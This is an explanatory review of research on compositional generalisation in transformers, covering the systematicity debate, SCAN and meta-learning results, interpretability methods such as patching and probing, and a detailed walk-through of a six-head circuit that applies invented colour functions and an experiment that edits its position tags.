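# Compositional rules inside transformers: the evidence for circuits and the effects of editing activations

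## What is compositional generalisation, and how can researchers look for rules inside a transformer?

Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of known parts correctly. Someone who learns the word "swap" by watching a cup and a spoon change places can then swap two chairs, or two objects they have never seen before. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026) open *Circuit explained* with the "swap" example and add that even infants apply rules such as "same or different" in unfamiliar settings. Swapping has a place for a first item and a place for a second, and it works the same way whatever items fill them. Each place is called a role, and the item in it is called a filler.

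Transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models, can sometimes do this too, though nobody writes a rule for swapping into them. Training adjusts a transformer's weights until its outputs fit the training data, and any procedure that achieves this can result. The weights are the millions or billions of numbers that define the network, and they stay fixed after training. The learned procedure might keep roles and fillers apart, roughly as the rule does, or it might be a patchwork of associations. Researchers can't always tell which from the outputs alone, because a patchwork can give the right answer on every case anyone has tried and still fail on the next.

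### The systematicity dispute

The argument over whether neural networks can generalise in this way is much older than the transformer. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that any native English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. They called this property of related mental abilities systematicity. Learning a language from an enormous phrase book lacks it, because a student can memorise any one page without knowing the rest. They explained systematicity by saying that thoughts, like sentences, have parts, so anyone who has the parts and can join them can also rearrange them. The networks of the day had no such parts, since a link between two units meant only that activity in one affected activity in the other.

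They also considered an obvious fix, in which a network represents "John loves Mary" as a set of features: John-as-agent, loves and Mary-as-patient. If "Bill hates Sally" is added, the set has two agents, two verbs and two patients, so it fits "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" equally well. Finer features, such as John-as-agent-of-loving-Mary, remove the ambiguity, but then the network needs about as many features as the language has sentences.

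A network can behave systematically, since it can implement a Turing machine and therefore any symbolic procedure. Fodor and Pylyshyn did not deny this, but objected that networks do not explain systematicity. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate the objection with a toy language that has exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A lookup table with four entries handles the language perfectly, but it does not explain why every speaker has all four sentences rather than just three.

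The best-known modern test is SCAN, a benchmark that Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced in *Generalization without Systematicity*. It has 20,910 commands made from 13 words, and a network has to translate each command into a series of actions, so "jump left" becomes a left turn and then a jump. Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sequence one word at a time. After training on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right.

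The next tests were harder. In one, the training data contained "jump" only on its own, alongside every combination of "walk", "run" and "look", and the test used "jump twice" and similar commands. The best network scored 1.2%. On commands that called for longer action sequences than any in training, the best score was 20.8%. When the networks had seen "turn left" only on its own, however, the best of them still combined it correctly 90.3% of the time, probably because the turning action occurs inside so many other commands ("walk left" includes a left turn). The networks seem to be sensitive to the contexts an item has already appeared in, which makes 99.8% on a random split much weaker evidence of a rule.

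Five years after their earlier study, Lake and Baroni (2023) got a very different result in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They used a standard transformer with about 1.4 million weights and changed only how it was trained. Each training episode used a newly invented language, with a handful of worked examples and a query. The query could combine a word with others even if the examples had shown it only in isolation. Memorising word meanings didn't help, because they changed with each episode. This method is called meta-learning because the model practises learning from examples. At test time its weights stay frozen, and it has to work out the new language from the examples in its input. On SCAN's "jump" test, the same architecture had an error rate of 99.27% with ordinary training and 0.22% with meta-learning. On an invented language that 25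 people also attempted, the people gave the answer the rules required 80.7% of the time, compared with 82.4% for the transformer.

Lake and Baroni listed several limits of the method. The error rate on SCAN's longer sequences was 100%, and they did not expect the model to succeed on episodes unlike those in training. Goodale and Mascarenhas later tested the most rule-bound version of the model on 100 random queries in the test language. It answered 51 of them correctly under every assignment of words to colours, and 25 under none. On one query its accuracy was 62% when green was the colour it had seen only in isolation and 16% when that colour was yellow, a difference no rule can justify. It could learn a word that means "repeat two to eight times" but failed when the word meant nine times, or once. Lake and Baroni had already warned of failures outside the training range, which covers the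 failures at nine and one. The yellow result falls within that range, so it is harder to explain away. Nobody has given these extra queries to people, so how far the model falls short of human performance on them is unknown.

The 2023 result still changed the question. A standard transformer can generalise compositionally over some range, but how it does so and what sets the range remain open. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) frame the current debate using the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the computational level, which covers the problem a system solves and the ideal solution, and the algorithmic level, which covers the steps and representations the system uses. They argue that symbolic rules remain a good description of the problem, for people and networks alike, but that rule-like behaviour no longer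 proves a symbolic algorithm, because networks now produce it too. They expect the way networks work to fall somewhere between a traditional symbol system and something quite different. Goodale and Mascarenhas are far less impressed by what networks can do, but they too are in effect asking for an account of the mechanism, since one of their main objections to the 2023 work is that it never explains the systematicity it reports.

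### What a transformer computes

A transformer breaks its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single symbols, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. From then on every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update for layer $\ell$, leaving out a rescaling step, as

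$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it enters the layer and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention step. Because every layer only adds, the final vector is the sum of the original token vector and everything that any component has written since. That is a great convenience for anyone who wants to know which component contributed what. The numbers in the stream, and all the other values the network computes for a particular input, are its activations. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed.

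Attention heads are the components that move information between positions. Let $X$ be a matrix with one row for each token's vector. A head computes

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{(XW_Q)(XW_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad Z = A\,(XW_VW_O)$$

The first formula determines which tokens the head reads from. Each token gets a query ($XW_Q$), which encodes what kind of token to attend to, and a key ($XW_K$), which encodes the features that queries are matched against. The product gives a score for every query with every key, and $d_{\text{head}}$, the length of these vectors, is used to keep the scores in a reasonable range. The softmax then turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one. The second formula gives what the head writes. Each token also has a value ($XW_V$), which holds the content to be passed on. $W_O$ converts this content back into the format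 of the residual stream, and the weights in $A$ determine how the results are combined across tokens. Tang and colleagues call the two halves the QK circuit and the OV circuit.

The split between the weights that determine where a head attends and those that determine what it copies suits rules fairly well. Suppose a model has to answer "red swap blue" and the first word of the answer should be "blue". A head at the answer position could attend to whichever token is marked "second item", regardless of which word it is, and then copy that word. Only experiments can show whether trained transformers do anything like this.

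Some transformers, including the one in the 2023 study, have two stacks of layers, an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that produces the output. Their decoders also contain cross-attention heads, whose queries come from the decoder and whose keys and values come from the encoder.

The other main component of a layer is the multilayer perceptron (MLP). It multiplies the vector at each position by a matrix to produce a much longer vector, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length. It processes each position separately, so it can transform the information already at a position but cannot bring in information from other positions. A circuit is a subset of these components, with the connections between them, that researchers propose as the mechanism of a particular behaviour.

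### Probing, removing, replacing and adding

The least invasive method is linear probing, which leaves the model unchanged. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, for example to predict from the vector at a token whether that token is the first or the second item. If the probe does well on fresh examples, the vector contains that information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. But this doesn't show that the model uses the information, because a vector can contain information that no later layer uses.

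To find out whether a model uses a component, researchers have to intervene on it. Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with zero, with its average over many inputs, or with its value on another input. If the behaviour breaks down, the component may have mattered, or the replacement may have pushed the model into a state that no real input produces. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the argument that zeros and averages both carry this risk, which is a reason to use a value from another input instead.

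Activation patching does that borrowing in a more deliberate way. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, a clean one on which the behaviour occurs and a corrupted one on which it does not, then copies a chosen activation from one run into the other and watches the answer. "Red swap blue" and "blue swap red" would make a good pair, because they differ in the one thing under study and share everything else. A common way to score the effect when copying from clean to corrupted is

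$$\text{score} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where $m$ is usually the gap between the model's scores for the two candidate answers. Zero means no effect and one means full restoration. There is a trap in the middle of the scale. If the gap is +3 on the clean input and −3 on the corrupted one, an edit that simply wipes out both preferences leaves a gap of 0 and earns a score of one half, although it has restored nothing.

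Path patching replaces an activation along only one route through the network. An early head may feed the query of a later head and also write directly to the output. Patching the early head's activation changes both effects, whereas path patching changes only the effect along the chosen route. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, describes it as patching applied to the edges of the network's computational graph. Researchers use it to turn a list of important heads into a diagram of how those heads are connected.

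Steering adds a vector chosen by the researcher to the activations while the model runs, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The vector might be the average difference between activations on polite and rude text. Steering aims to change behaviour and can succeed without anyone understanding why. Conversely, Barez and colleagues caution that good causal evidence for a mechanism does not guarantee reliable control, and that an edit that works on one model may fail on another.

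### Necessary parts and sufficient parts

The direction of a patch matters more than one might expect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) shows why with two imaginary circuits. In each, components A and B feed into component C, and only C feeds into the output. In the AND circuit, C is on when both A and B are on. In the OR circuit, C is on when at least one is. A and B are both on for the clean input and both off for the corrupted input.

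| Circuit | Copy clean A into the corrupted run | Copy corrupted A into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | Nothing happens, since B is still off | The behaviour breaks |
| C = A OR B | The behaviour returns | Nothing happens, since B is still on |

The right-hand column tests whether A is necessary, as does ablation. In the OR circuit, this test gives a false negative. Switching off either A or B alone changes nothing, so a researcher who removes parts one at a time concludes that neither does anything, yet switching off both removes the behaviour. The left-hand column tests whether A is sufficient, which in this field means sufficient given whatever the corrupted run already supplies. In the AND circuit, this test misses both A and B, although the behaviour needs both. An experiment in only one direction will therefore miss either the parts that are necessary but not sufficient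 or the parts that are sufficient but not necessary.

Real networks contain a lot of OR-like redundancy. Two heads may do the same job, or a later head may take over a job only when an earlier head is removed. Researchers can't test every combination of heads in a network of any real size, since even 32 heads have 496 pairs and over four billion subsets. Tang and colleagues found redundancy even in a very small transformer. They settled for a minimal sufficient circuit, one that can produce the behaviour on its own and in which every head has a distinct role. This doesn't rule out another circuit that would have worked as well.

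A single intervention is not enough evidence for a circuit. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls for a combination of results: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement for the circuit preserves it, and the effects hold on examples not used to find the circuit.

### Three tests of a rule-like mechanism

A proposed circuit could meet all those criteria and still not implement a rule, because it might accurately describe how a network looks up memorised answers. Three further tests help distinguish rules from lookup.

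First, the mechanism has to work on new fillers, meaning items that did not appear in that role in training, and it should use the same components for them as for familiar items. SCAN's "jump" test is the right kind of test for this, but its random split is too weak. Success can also be partial, as with the model that did worse when the held-out colour was yellow.

The second test is whether the model represents the role separately from the filler. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) explain the difficulty in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. If a network encoded a sentence by adding up one vector per word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same total. Separate vectors for "cats as subject" and "cats as object" would tell the sentences apart, but this is the same as the 1988 repair. The network would need a new vector for every pairing of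 word and role, and nothing it had learned about cats as subjects would help with a word that had never appeared as a subject in its training data.

One solution, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed, gives each filler a vector $f$ and each role a vector $r$, multiplies them into a grid of numbers and adds up the grids:

$$\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i$$

If the subject role is $(1,0)$ and the object role is $(0,1)$, the product puts a subject filler's vector in the first column of the grid and an object filler's vector in the second. Multiplying the grid by either role vector recovers that role's filler. Where role vectors overlap, as $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ do, each role needs a specially computed multiplier instead, but the recovery is still exact as long as the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Any new filler works in any role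 from the start. McCoy and colleagues fitted vectors of this form, after a further linear transformation, to the activations of seven language models and found that they approximated the originals closely. In their tests, replacing a network's own vectors with the fitted ones changed its behaviour little or not at all. The fit also held for sentences with "scientist" as the subject when they had fitted it only on sentences where "scientist" had some other role.

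Perfect separation of role and filler is probably too strict a requirement. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* notes that human inference is also sensitive to content in ways that are hard to reconcile with strict independence. It seems better to treat this test as a matter of degree.

Third, changing the represented role should change the answer as the rule predicts. McCoy and colleagues took the sentence "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" and edited the activations to move "clever" from the role of the subject's adjective to that of the object's. The network then behaved as if the input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". For "red swap blue", an edit that exchanges the two roles should turn the answer "blue red" into "red blue". If the network outputs "green" or nonsense instead, the edit has only damaged something. This is the most demanding of the three tests,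 because the researcher has to name the new answer in advance and nearly every other output counts as a failure. It can still mislead if an edit close to the end of the network directly raises the score of the predicted word, which changes the answer without changing the steps that led up to it.

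## How does a small transformer apply a rule it has just been shown?

Tang and colleagues wanted to trace a rule from the prompt to the answer, so they needed a transformer small enough to analyse one attention head at a time. They started from Lake and Baroni's 2023 study, in which a transformer learned invented languages from examples in its input, and reduced the language to letters and colours.

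Each prompt contains a question and a few definitions. Some definitions give a letter a colour, as in A=red. Others define a function, which is a letter that takes one or two other letters and puts their colours in a certain order. One prompt might contain:

- the question A S B
- the colour definitions A=red, B=blue and D=pink
- the function definition B S D = pink blue pink

In the function definition, pink is D's colour and blue is B's. So S gives the colour of the letter after it, then of the letter before it, then of the letter after it again. A S B therefore becomes blue red blue. This is a good example because B comes first in the definition and third in the question, so a model that kept blue in the middle of the answer would get it wrong.

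The nine letters get new meanings in every episode, so the same letter can name one of the six colours in one episode and a function in the next. An episode has three or four colour definitions and two to four function definitions. Each function produces a random sequence of two to five colours from its arguments.

The model has an encoder that reads the whole prompt and a decoder that writes the answer one colour at a time, beginning from a start marker and finishing with an end marker. Each has two layers, with eight attention heads per layer, and the residual stream holds 128 numbers for each token. Tang and colleagues trained the model on 10,000 episodes for 50 passes, then froze its weights and tested it on another 2,000, where its accuracy was 94%. The preprint, *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2025), had reported 98% for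 a model of the same size trained on the same number of episodes. The published paper does not explain the difference.

A test episode could reuse a colour definition or a function from training, but never the complete combination, so the model couldn't recall whole episodes. The test is still milder than it may sound, because nine letters and six colours make only 54 possible colour definitions. The training episodes contain at least 30,000 between them, so the model must have seen A=red hundreds of times. The number of possible functions is also small, since two arguments and a result of two to five colours allow at most 60 orderings. SCAN's "jump" test is stricter because it keeps a word out of a role for the whole of training. Even so, the model here has to take the rule from the prompt rather than keep the answers in its weights, because A is red in one episode and yellow, or a function,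 in another.

### Unbind, rebind, produce

A programmer could solve the task with two lookups. Write $t_k$ for the place, in the function definition, of the letter behind the $k$-th colour of the result. Write $q(i)$ for the letter in place $i$ of the question, and $c$ for the mapping from letters to colours. The $k$-th colour of the answer is then

$$c\big(q(t_k)\big)$$

S is in the second place, so its arguments are in places 1 and 3. The programmer gets $t = (3, 1, 3)$ from "pink blue pink", and $q(1) = A$ and $q(3) = B$ from the question. The answer is $c(B)$, $c(A)$, $c(B)$, which is "blue red blue".

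The transformer reaches the same result by a different route. It attaches places to the colours in advance, like tags, and then finds the right colour by matching tags. Tang and colleagues divide the work into three steps, which they call unbind, rebind and produce, and they identify six main heads that carry them out. In the example, the tags develop like this:

| Step | Head | Where it is | Position tags afterwards |
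|---|---|---|---|
| Unbind | Primitive-Retrieval and Function-Retrieval | Encoder, layer 2 | Colours in the definition of S: pink 3rd, blue 1st, pink 3rd |
| Rebind | Question-Broadcast | Encoder, layer 1 | Letters: A 1st, B 3rd, D none |
| Rebind | Primitive-Pairing | Encoder, layer 2 | Colours: red 1st, blue 3rd, pink none |
| Produce | RHS-Scanner | Decoder, layer 1 | Start marker 3rd, then blue 1st, then red 3rd |
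| Produce | Output | Decoder, layer 2 | Matches 3rd with blue, 1st with red, 3rd with blue |

Unbinding converts the definition of S into a list of positions. Through the Primitive-Retrieval Head, each colour in "pink blue pink" attends to its corresponding letter on the left-hand side, so both pinks read from D and the blue reads from B. "Primitive" is the paper's word for a letter that names a colour. Through the Function-Retrieval Head, all three colours also read from S. Together, these readings are enough to determine that D comes third and B comes first. The definition becomes "3rd, 1st, 3rd", whatever the colours are.

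The pairing of pink with D comes from D=pink elsewhere in the prompt, not from the string B S D = pink blue pink itself, so some earlier component has to bring it in before pink can attend to D. In Tang and colleagues' description, none of the six heads does this.

Rebinding gives a place to each colour needed to answer the question. In the Question-Broadcast Head, each letter in the definitions attends to the same letter in the question and copies its place. The A in A=red gets 1st and the B in B=blue gets 3rd. D does not occur in the question, so it gets no place. In the Primitive-Pairing Head, each colour then attends to its letter and copies that letter's place, so red is tagged 1st and blue 3rd.

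Blue now has two different tags. It has the tag 1st from the definition of S, because B comes first in B S D, and the tag 3rd from the question, because B comes third in A S B. Both are correct, and they don't interfere because the Output Head uses the tags from the definition in its queries and the tags from the question in its keys, then compares the two.

The decoder begins with only the start marker. The start marker attends to the first colour in the definition's result, pink, through the RHS-Scanner Head ("RHS" is short for right-hand side), and picks up pink's tag, 3rd. In the last step, the Output Head compares this tag with the tags from the question. Blue has the tag 3rd, so the start marker attends to blue, and the head copies "blue" to the output. This blue becomes the decoder's second token, which attends to the second colour in the definition and picks up the tag 1st, so the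 next output is red. Red becomes the third token, which attends to the third colour and picks up 3rd, so the output is blue again. Tang and colleagues name no head that determines when the model writes the end marker.

Tang and colleagues also don't explain how the model chooses among definitions. Every prompt has at least two function definitions, and in one of their illustrations the start marker attends to the first colour of three of them. The heads they name could in principle narrow the choice, but the paper doesn't test this. If the Question-Broadcast Head also marks the S in the definition as a letter that occurs in the question, the Function-Retrieval Head could pass the mark on to the colours next to the S, and the RHS-Scanner Head could favour the marked colours.

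The network doesn't run the three steps in their logical order. Question-Broadcast is in the first encoder layer, so half of the rebinding is done before unbinding begins. The Primitive-Pairing Head and the two retrieval heads run at the same time in the second layer. This works because unbinding needs only the definition, and rebinding needs only the question and the colours.

### Why a relative place takes two heads

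The colours in a definition read from S as well as from their own letters, even though the place of S in the definition never changes, because a transformer represents each token's position in the whole prompt. At the input, the model adds to each token's vector another vector that depends only on that position. With the definitions in the order given above, and every letter, colour and separator counted as one token, the B, S and D of the function definition are tokens 17, 18 and 19.

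The Primitive-Retrieval Head therefore gives pink the position 19. Identifying D as the third letter of its definition also requires the position of S, which the Function-Retrieval Head supplies. Position 19 alone is not enough, because D would still be third if another function definition of the same length came first and moved B, S and D to tokens 25, 26 and 27. Since $19 - 18 = +1$, D comes after S and must be in third place, while $17 - 18 = -1$ puts B in first place. These differences are the same wherever the definition appears, but they give the right place only if S is in the middle, and the circuit fails when S is elsewhere.

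Tang and colleagues support the subtraction hypothesis with ablations. When they ablated the contributions of all the other encoder heads, the two retrieval heads were enough to get the place information to the RHS-Scanner Head and on to the Output Head's queries. When they ablated either retrieval head alone, the information in the RHS-Scanner Head's output broke down. These results are what one would expect if the model compares two positions, but they do not show where the comparison happens. Tang and colleagues assign it to the RHS-Scanner Head. However, they did not examine the MLPs, and the one between the retrieval heads and the decoder could do the kind of calculation that turns two positions into one place.

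### Tracing the circuit backwards

Tang and colleagues found the heads in reverse order, starting from the answer. Before it writes a word, a transformer computes a score, called a logit, for every word it might write. Because the residual stream is a sum of everything the components have written, each logit is also a sum, apart from a final rescaling, and researchers can calculate each head's contribution to it. Tang and colleagues used this method, called logit attribution, to identify the Output Head, a cross-attention head in the second layer that contributed more than any other decoder head to the logits of the correct words.

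They then found that, for the first three words of the answer, the token the head attended to most was the word the model produced next in more than 90% of cases. After the third word, two other heads in the same layer partly compensated for its errors. They also found that the vector the head outputs for "red" lined up closely with the vector the model uses to score that word, and much less with the vectors for randomly chosen words. So the head copies whatever it attends to, and what remains to be explained is how it attends to the right colour.

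An earlier head can influence a later one through the later head's queries, keys or values. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) calls these Q-, K- and V-composition. Tang and colleagues separately traced the heads that influence the Output Head's keys (the K-circuit) and those that influence its queries (the Q-circuit).

For this they used path patching. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced the technique to find out how GPT-2 small, an early language model, picks the right name to end a sentence. If Mary and John are at a store and John hands somebody a drink, for example, the name should be Mary. Wang and colleagues took their replacement activations from sentences with other names. Tang and colleagues mostly used a head's average output instead, and got similar results with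 random samples. Their version takes three runs:

1. Run the model normally and save every activation.
2. Hold the other direct inputs to the target head at their saved values, replace the source head's output with its average, and record how the target head's activation changes.
3. Run the model again with the changed activation in the target head, and measure the effect.

Most of these experiments measured whether the Output Head still attended to the right colour, not whether the model still gave the right answer. When the researchers tested the heads that feed the Output Head's keys, they also froze its queries at their normal values. Otherwise an ablation could have changed both the keys and the queries, and they could not have told which was responsible for a change in attention.

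They also tested a longer chain. After finding that the Primitive-Pairing Head feeds the Output Head's keys, they looked for the heads that feed the Primitive-Pairing Head's values. They averaged out all the other direct routes into the Output Head's keys, so that upstream heads could affect those keys only through the Primitive-Pairing Head. The Question-Broadcast Head mattered most. Testing a chain with $N$ links takes $N + 1$ runs of the model.

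### Keeping one head or removing one

Researchers can use the average to test whether a head is sufficient or necessary for the target to work. In a keep-only-one-head test, they replace all but one of the heads that feed the target with their averages. If the target still works, the remaining head is sufficient. In an ablate-only-one-head test, they replace only one head with its average. If the target stops working, that head is necessary.

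These tests have the same weaknesses as one-directional patching of the AND and OR circuits. The ablate-only-one test misses a head when other heads supply the same information, and the keep-only-one test misses heads that each supply only part of what the target needs.

Tang and colleagues used the keep-only-one test by default and removed heads one at a time when that test found no dominant head. On the K side, the keep-only-one test identified the Primitive-Pairing and Question-Broadcast Heads. On the Q side, it found no single encoder head that could supply the information the RHS-Scanner Head needs, and removing heads one at a time then identified the Primitive-Retrieval and Function-Retrieval Heads. The keep-only-one test's failure on the Q side is some evidence for the account, in which one head supplies a letter's position and the other supplies the position of S, so keeping either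 one alone should fail.

Both tests would still miss a head if the two cases were combined. If the target needs two pieces of information and two heads supply each of them, keeping only one head is not enough, and removing one head has no effect because its duplicate still supplies the same information. Something close to this occurs in the model. Another head in the second encoder layer performs a weaker version of the Primitive-Retrieval Head's function, and removing the main head had a visible effect only because this duplicate is weaker. The tests could have missed heads with equally strong duplicates.

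### What the heads carry

Path patching finds the heads that matter but does not show what they do. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about localisation in general, the search for the parts of a network that matter for a behaviour. Tang and colleagues first looked at which tokens each head attends to, and most of the heads' names come from these patterns. But an attention pattern shows only where a head reads from, so the claim that the heads pass on the letters' places, rather than some other property of the letters, needed separate evidence.

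So they collected the Question-Broadcast Head's output for the letters in many prompts. They reduced each output to two numbers by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, and plotted the results. The points fell into clear clusters according to the letter's place in the question. The same clusters appeared in the output of the Primitive-Pairing Head, where the points now stood for colours, and again in the Output Head's keys. To measure how strong the clustering was, they used

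$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{SS_{\text{res}}}{SS_{\text{total}}}$$

where $SS_{\text{total}}$ is the total variation in the activations and $SS_{\text{res}}$ is the variation that remains once the place is known. A value of 1 means that the place accounts for all the variation, and a value near 0 means that it accounts for almost none.

They then ablated heads and looked at the clusters again. Ablating the Question-Broadcast Head and another head that does a similar job removed the clusters from the Primitive-Pairing Head's output. Ablating the Primitive-Pairing Head and its own backup broke up the clusters in the Output Head's keys. Ablating the RHS-Scanner Head and two heads like it removed the clusters from the Output Head's queries, which are compared with those keys. The clusters therefore reflect place information that travels through these heads.

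Activations for different letters in the same place clustered together, which is also good evidence that the model represents a role (the place) separately from its filler (the letter). If it had a separate representation for each pairing, such as A-in-first-place and B-in-first-place, the activations could have formed a cluster for every pairing. The clusters do not establish that the Output Head uses the places to choose a colour. To test this, Tang and colleagues swapped the places of two letters inside the running model, and the head's attention moved to the other colour, as the account predicts.

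The six roles overlap somewhat in the network. Tang and colleagues had to remove the Primitive-Retrieval Head along with the Primitive-Pairing Head because it acted as a backup, so a head they assign to the Q-circuit also works in the K-circuit. The overlap makes sense because both heads connect colours to the letters that name them. In a second model, a single head did both jobs. Tang and colleagues trained this model, which had three encoder and three decoder layers but only four heads per layer, on functions with up to five arguments and answers of up to 16 tokens. It scored 96.0%, and apart from this merger they found all the important heads again. They suspect that the two jobs merged because they are similar and heads were scarcer. Two models are not many, but the second had a different architecture and a harder task, so the first circuit was probably not an accident of one training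 run.

It is harder to say how much of the model's behaviour the six heads explain. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that a convincing account of attention patterns can leave much of a model's behaviour unexplained. They tested the standard account of induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding the previous occurrence of the current token and copying what came after it. Their model was a transformer with two layers and no MLPs. On their scale, 0% corresponds to assuming that the induction heads do nothing, and 100% to the full model's performance on every example. The simplest version of the account, which has three parts, scored 28.2%. Allowing more routes through the first layer raised this to 48.6%. The account was right about the main routes, but the model also used many others. Tang and colleagues describe their circuit as sufficient, but they do not report the model's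 accuracy with only the six heads running, so there is no comparable figure.

The largest omission is the MLPs. Tang and colleagues analysed only attention heads, citing Wang and colleagues' finding that MLPs are less relevant in tasks of this type. Wang and colleagues' GPT-2 results support this only in part. Removing any one MLP layer after the first did little harm to GPT-2's choice of names, but removing all of those layers together moved the average gap between the scores of the right and wrong names from 3.56 in favour of the right name to 1.1 in favour of the wrong one. Wang and colleagues left the role of the MLPs for future work.

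It still makes sense to begin with the heads, because only attention moves information between positions, and the task mostly requires moving information. But the MLPs kept running in all of the experiments, so when Tang and colleagues call some heads sufficient, they mean sufficient with every MLP in place. The heads explain where the information goes, while the MLPs may do part of the processing at each position, including the comparison of positions.

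### Does the model store the function?

The circuit applies S correctly, but it is unclear whether the model internally represents what S does. Other researchers had found function vectors in large language models, which are single vectors that can make a model carry out a particular task. For the published version of their paper, Tang and colleagues looked for something similar by training linear probes to identify the function from the residual stream and attention outputs at every token position. The probes did no better than chance.

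They conclude that the model stores no explicit function vector. On their reading, the letter S works as a pointer to a definition in the prompt. The model extracts an order of places from that definition and outputs colours in that order, without representing "second, first, second again" as an operation.

The failure of a linear probe is weaker evidence than its success would have been. Barez and colleagues note that low accuracy can mean either that the information is absent or that the probe is too simple to extract it, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives the same warning about linear probes in particular. For example, in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), linear probes did poorly at reading the board state from a transformer trained to make legal moves in Othello, but non-linear probes did well. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of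 Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) then showed that linear probes could read the board. The first study had labelled the discs black and white, but the network linearly represented them as belonging to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent.

Labels also matter for Tang and colleagues' probes, which tested for "each function's identity", a term they do not define further. It probably means the function's pattern, such as third, first, third. It can hardly mean the letter, since the vector at the token S starts out with information about which letter it is, and a probe there should succeed easily. The circuit spreads the pattern across the definition, with one tag on each colour. If each probe read one position at a time, it had access to only one tag, and "3rd" on the first colour fits half of the possible patterns. A probe given the activations of the whole definition at once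 might have identified the function.

The negative result fits the circuit well. It makes it unlikely that any single position holds a simple, linear summary of the function, but it doesn't show that the model fails to encode what its functions mean. The sequence of tags still fully specifies S, because S only puts its arguments' colours in an order. The decoder uses the tags one at a time, without having to combine them.

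The model can solve this task by copying because every colour in the answer is already in the prompt, so it only has to select which one to copy. The answer to a function such as addition often does not appear in the question, so copying can't produce it. For functions like that, Tang and colleagues expect transformers to rely on fixed, dictionary-like transformations, often in the MLPs, and they think a larger model could contain both kinds of mechanism.

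## Does editing that circuit change the model's answer?

If the Output Head picks a colour by comparing places, we should be able to predict which colours it will pick when we change the places inside the running model. Tang and colleagues tested this by swapping the places of the two argument letters in the question, so that A counted as third and B as first.

The Question-Broadcast Head, where the route to the Output Head's keys begins, is in the first encoder layer. The vector it reads at each letter is therefore still the sum of a letter vector and a position vector, apart from a rescaling. Tang and colleagues swapped the position vectors of A and B in this head's values and changed nothing else in the head. As a result, the A in A=red still attended to the A in the question but picked up third position instead of first.

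They also froze the Q-circuit, which supplies the places from the function definition. The Question-Broadcast Head writes to the letters in B S D as well, so the swap could have leaked into that side of the comparison. If first and third had changed places on both sides, the two changes would have cancelled out and the answer would have stayed the same. With the Q-circuit frozen, the Output Head keeps looking for third, first and third:

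| Place the Output Head looks for | Colour with that place, before the swap | Colour with that place, after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| 3rd | blue | red |
| 1st | red | blue |
| 3rd | blue | red |

A fully successful swap should therefore turn "blue red blue" into "red blue red", which is also the correct answer to the question B S A. As a control, Tang and colleagues shuffled the position vectors at random. The swap would not be evidence for their account if any disturbance of the positions had the same effect.

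### The effect on attention and on the answer

The Output Head's attention moved from the originally correct colour to the swapped one, as Tang and colleagues had predicted, and the random shuffles produced no such shift. They reported only this result in their 2025 preprint, where they acknowledged that they had not fully changed the model's predicted tokens.

The published paper also reports the effect on the answers, which is much smaller. Accuracy fell from 94% to 76%. The logits of the correct colours fell and those of the swapped colours rose, but the exchange was only partial. Again, the random shuffles did not reproduce the pattern.

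*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, applies the demanding standard that editing a component should have the same effect as changing the variable it is supposed to encode. If the edit gave full control by this standard, the edited model would answer A S B just as the unedited model answers B S A. Accuracy on the original question would drop almost to zero, and the swapped answer would appear about 94% of the time. The edited model still gave the original answer in 76% of cases, so it gave the swapped answer in at most 24%. Tang and colleagues do not report how often it did.

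The edit may have been stronger than this suggests. Some functions take a single argument, so questions that use them have no second letter to swap with. Tang and colleagues do not report whether they excluded these questions. If they kept them, part of the 76% comes from prompts that the edit could not have changed.

The fall in accuracy is also the weakest part of the evidence, because almost any damage to a network lowers its accuracy. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) warns that crude edits, such as replacing activations with zeros, can make a model's outputs noisy. Such a model would get A S B wrong but would be unlikely to answer "red blue red". Three colours, each chosen from six, can be written in 216 ways, so a model choosing them at random would give that answer less than 0.5% of the time.

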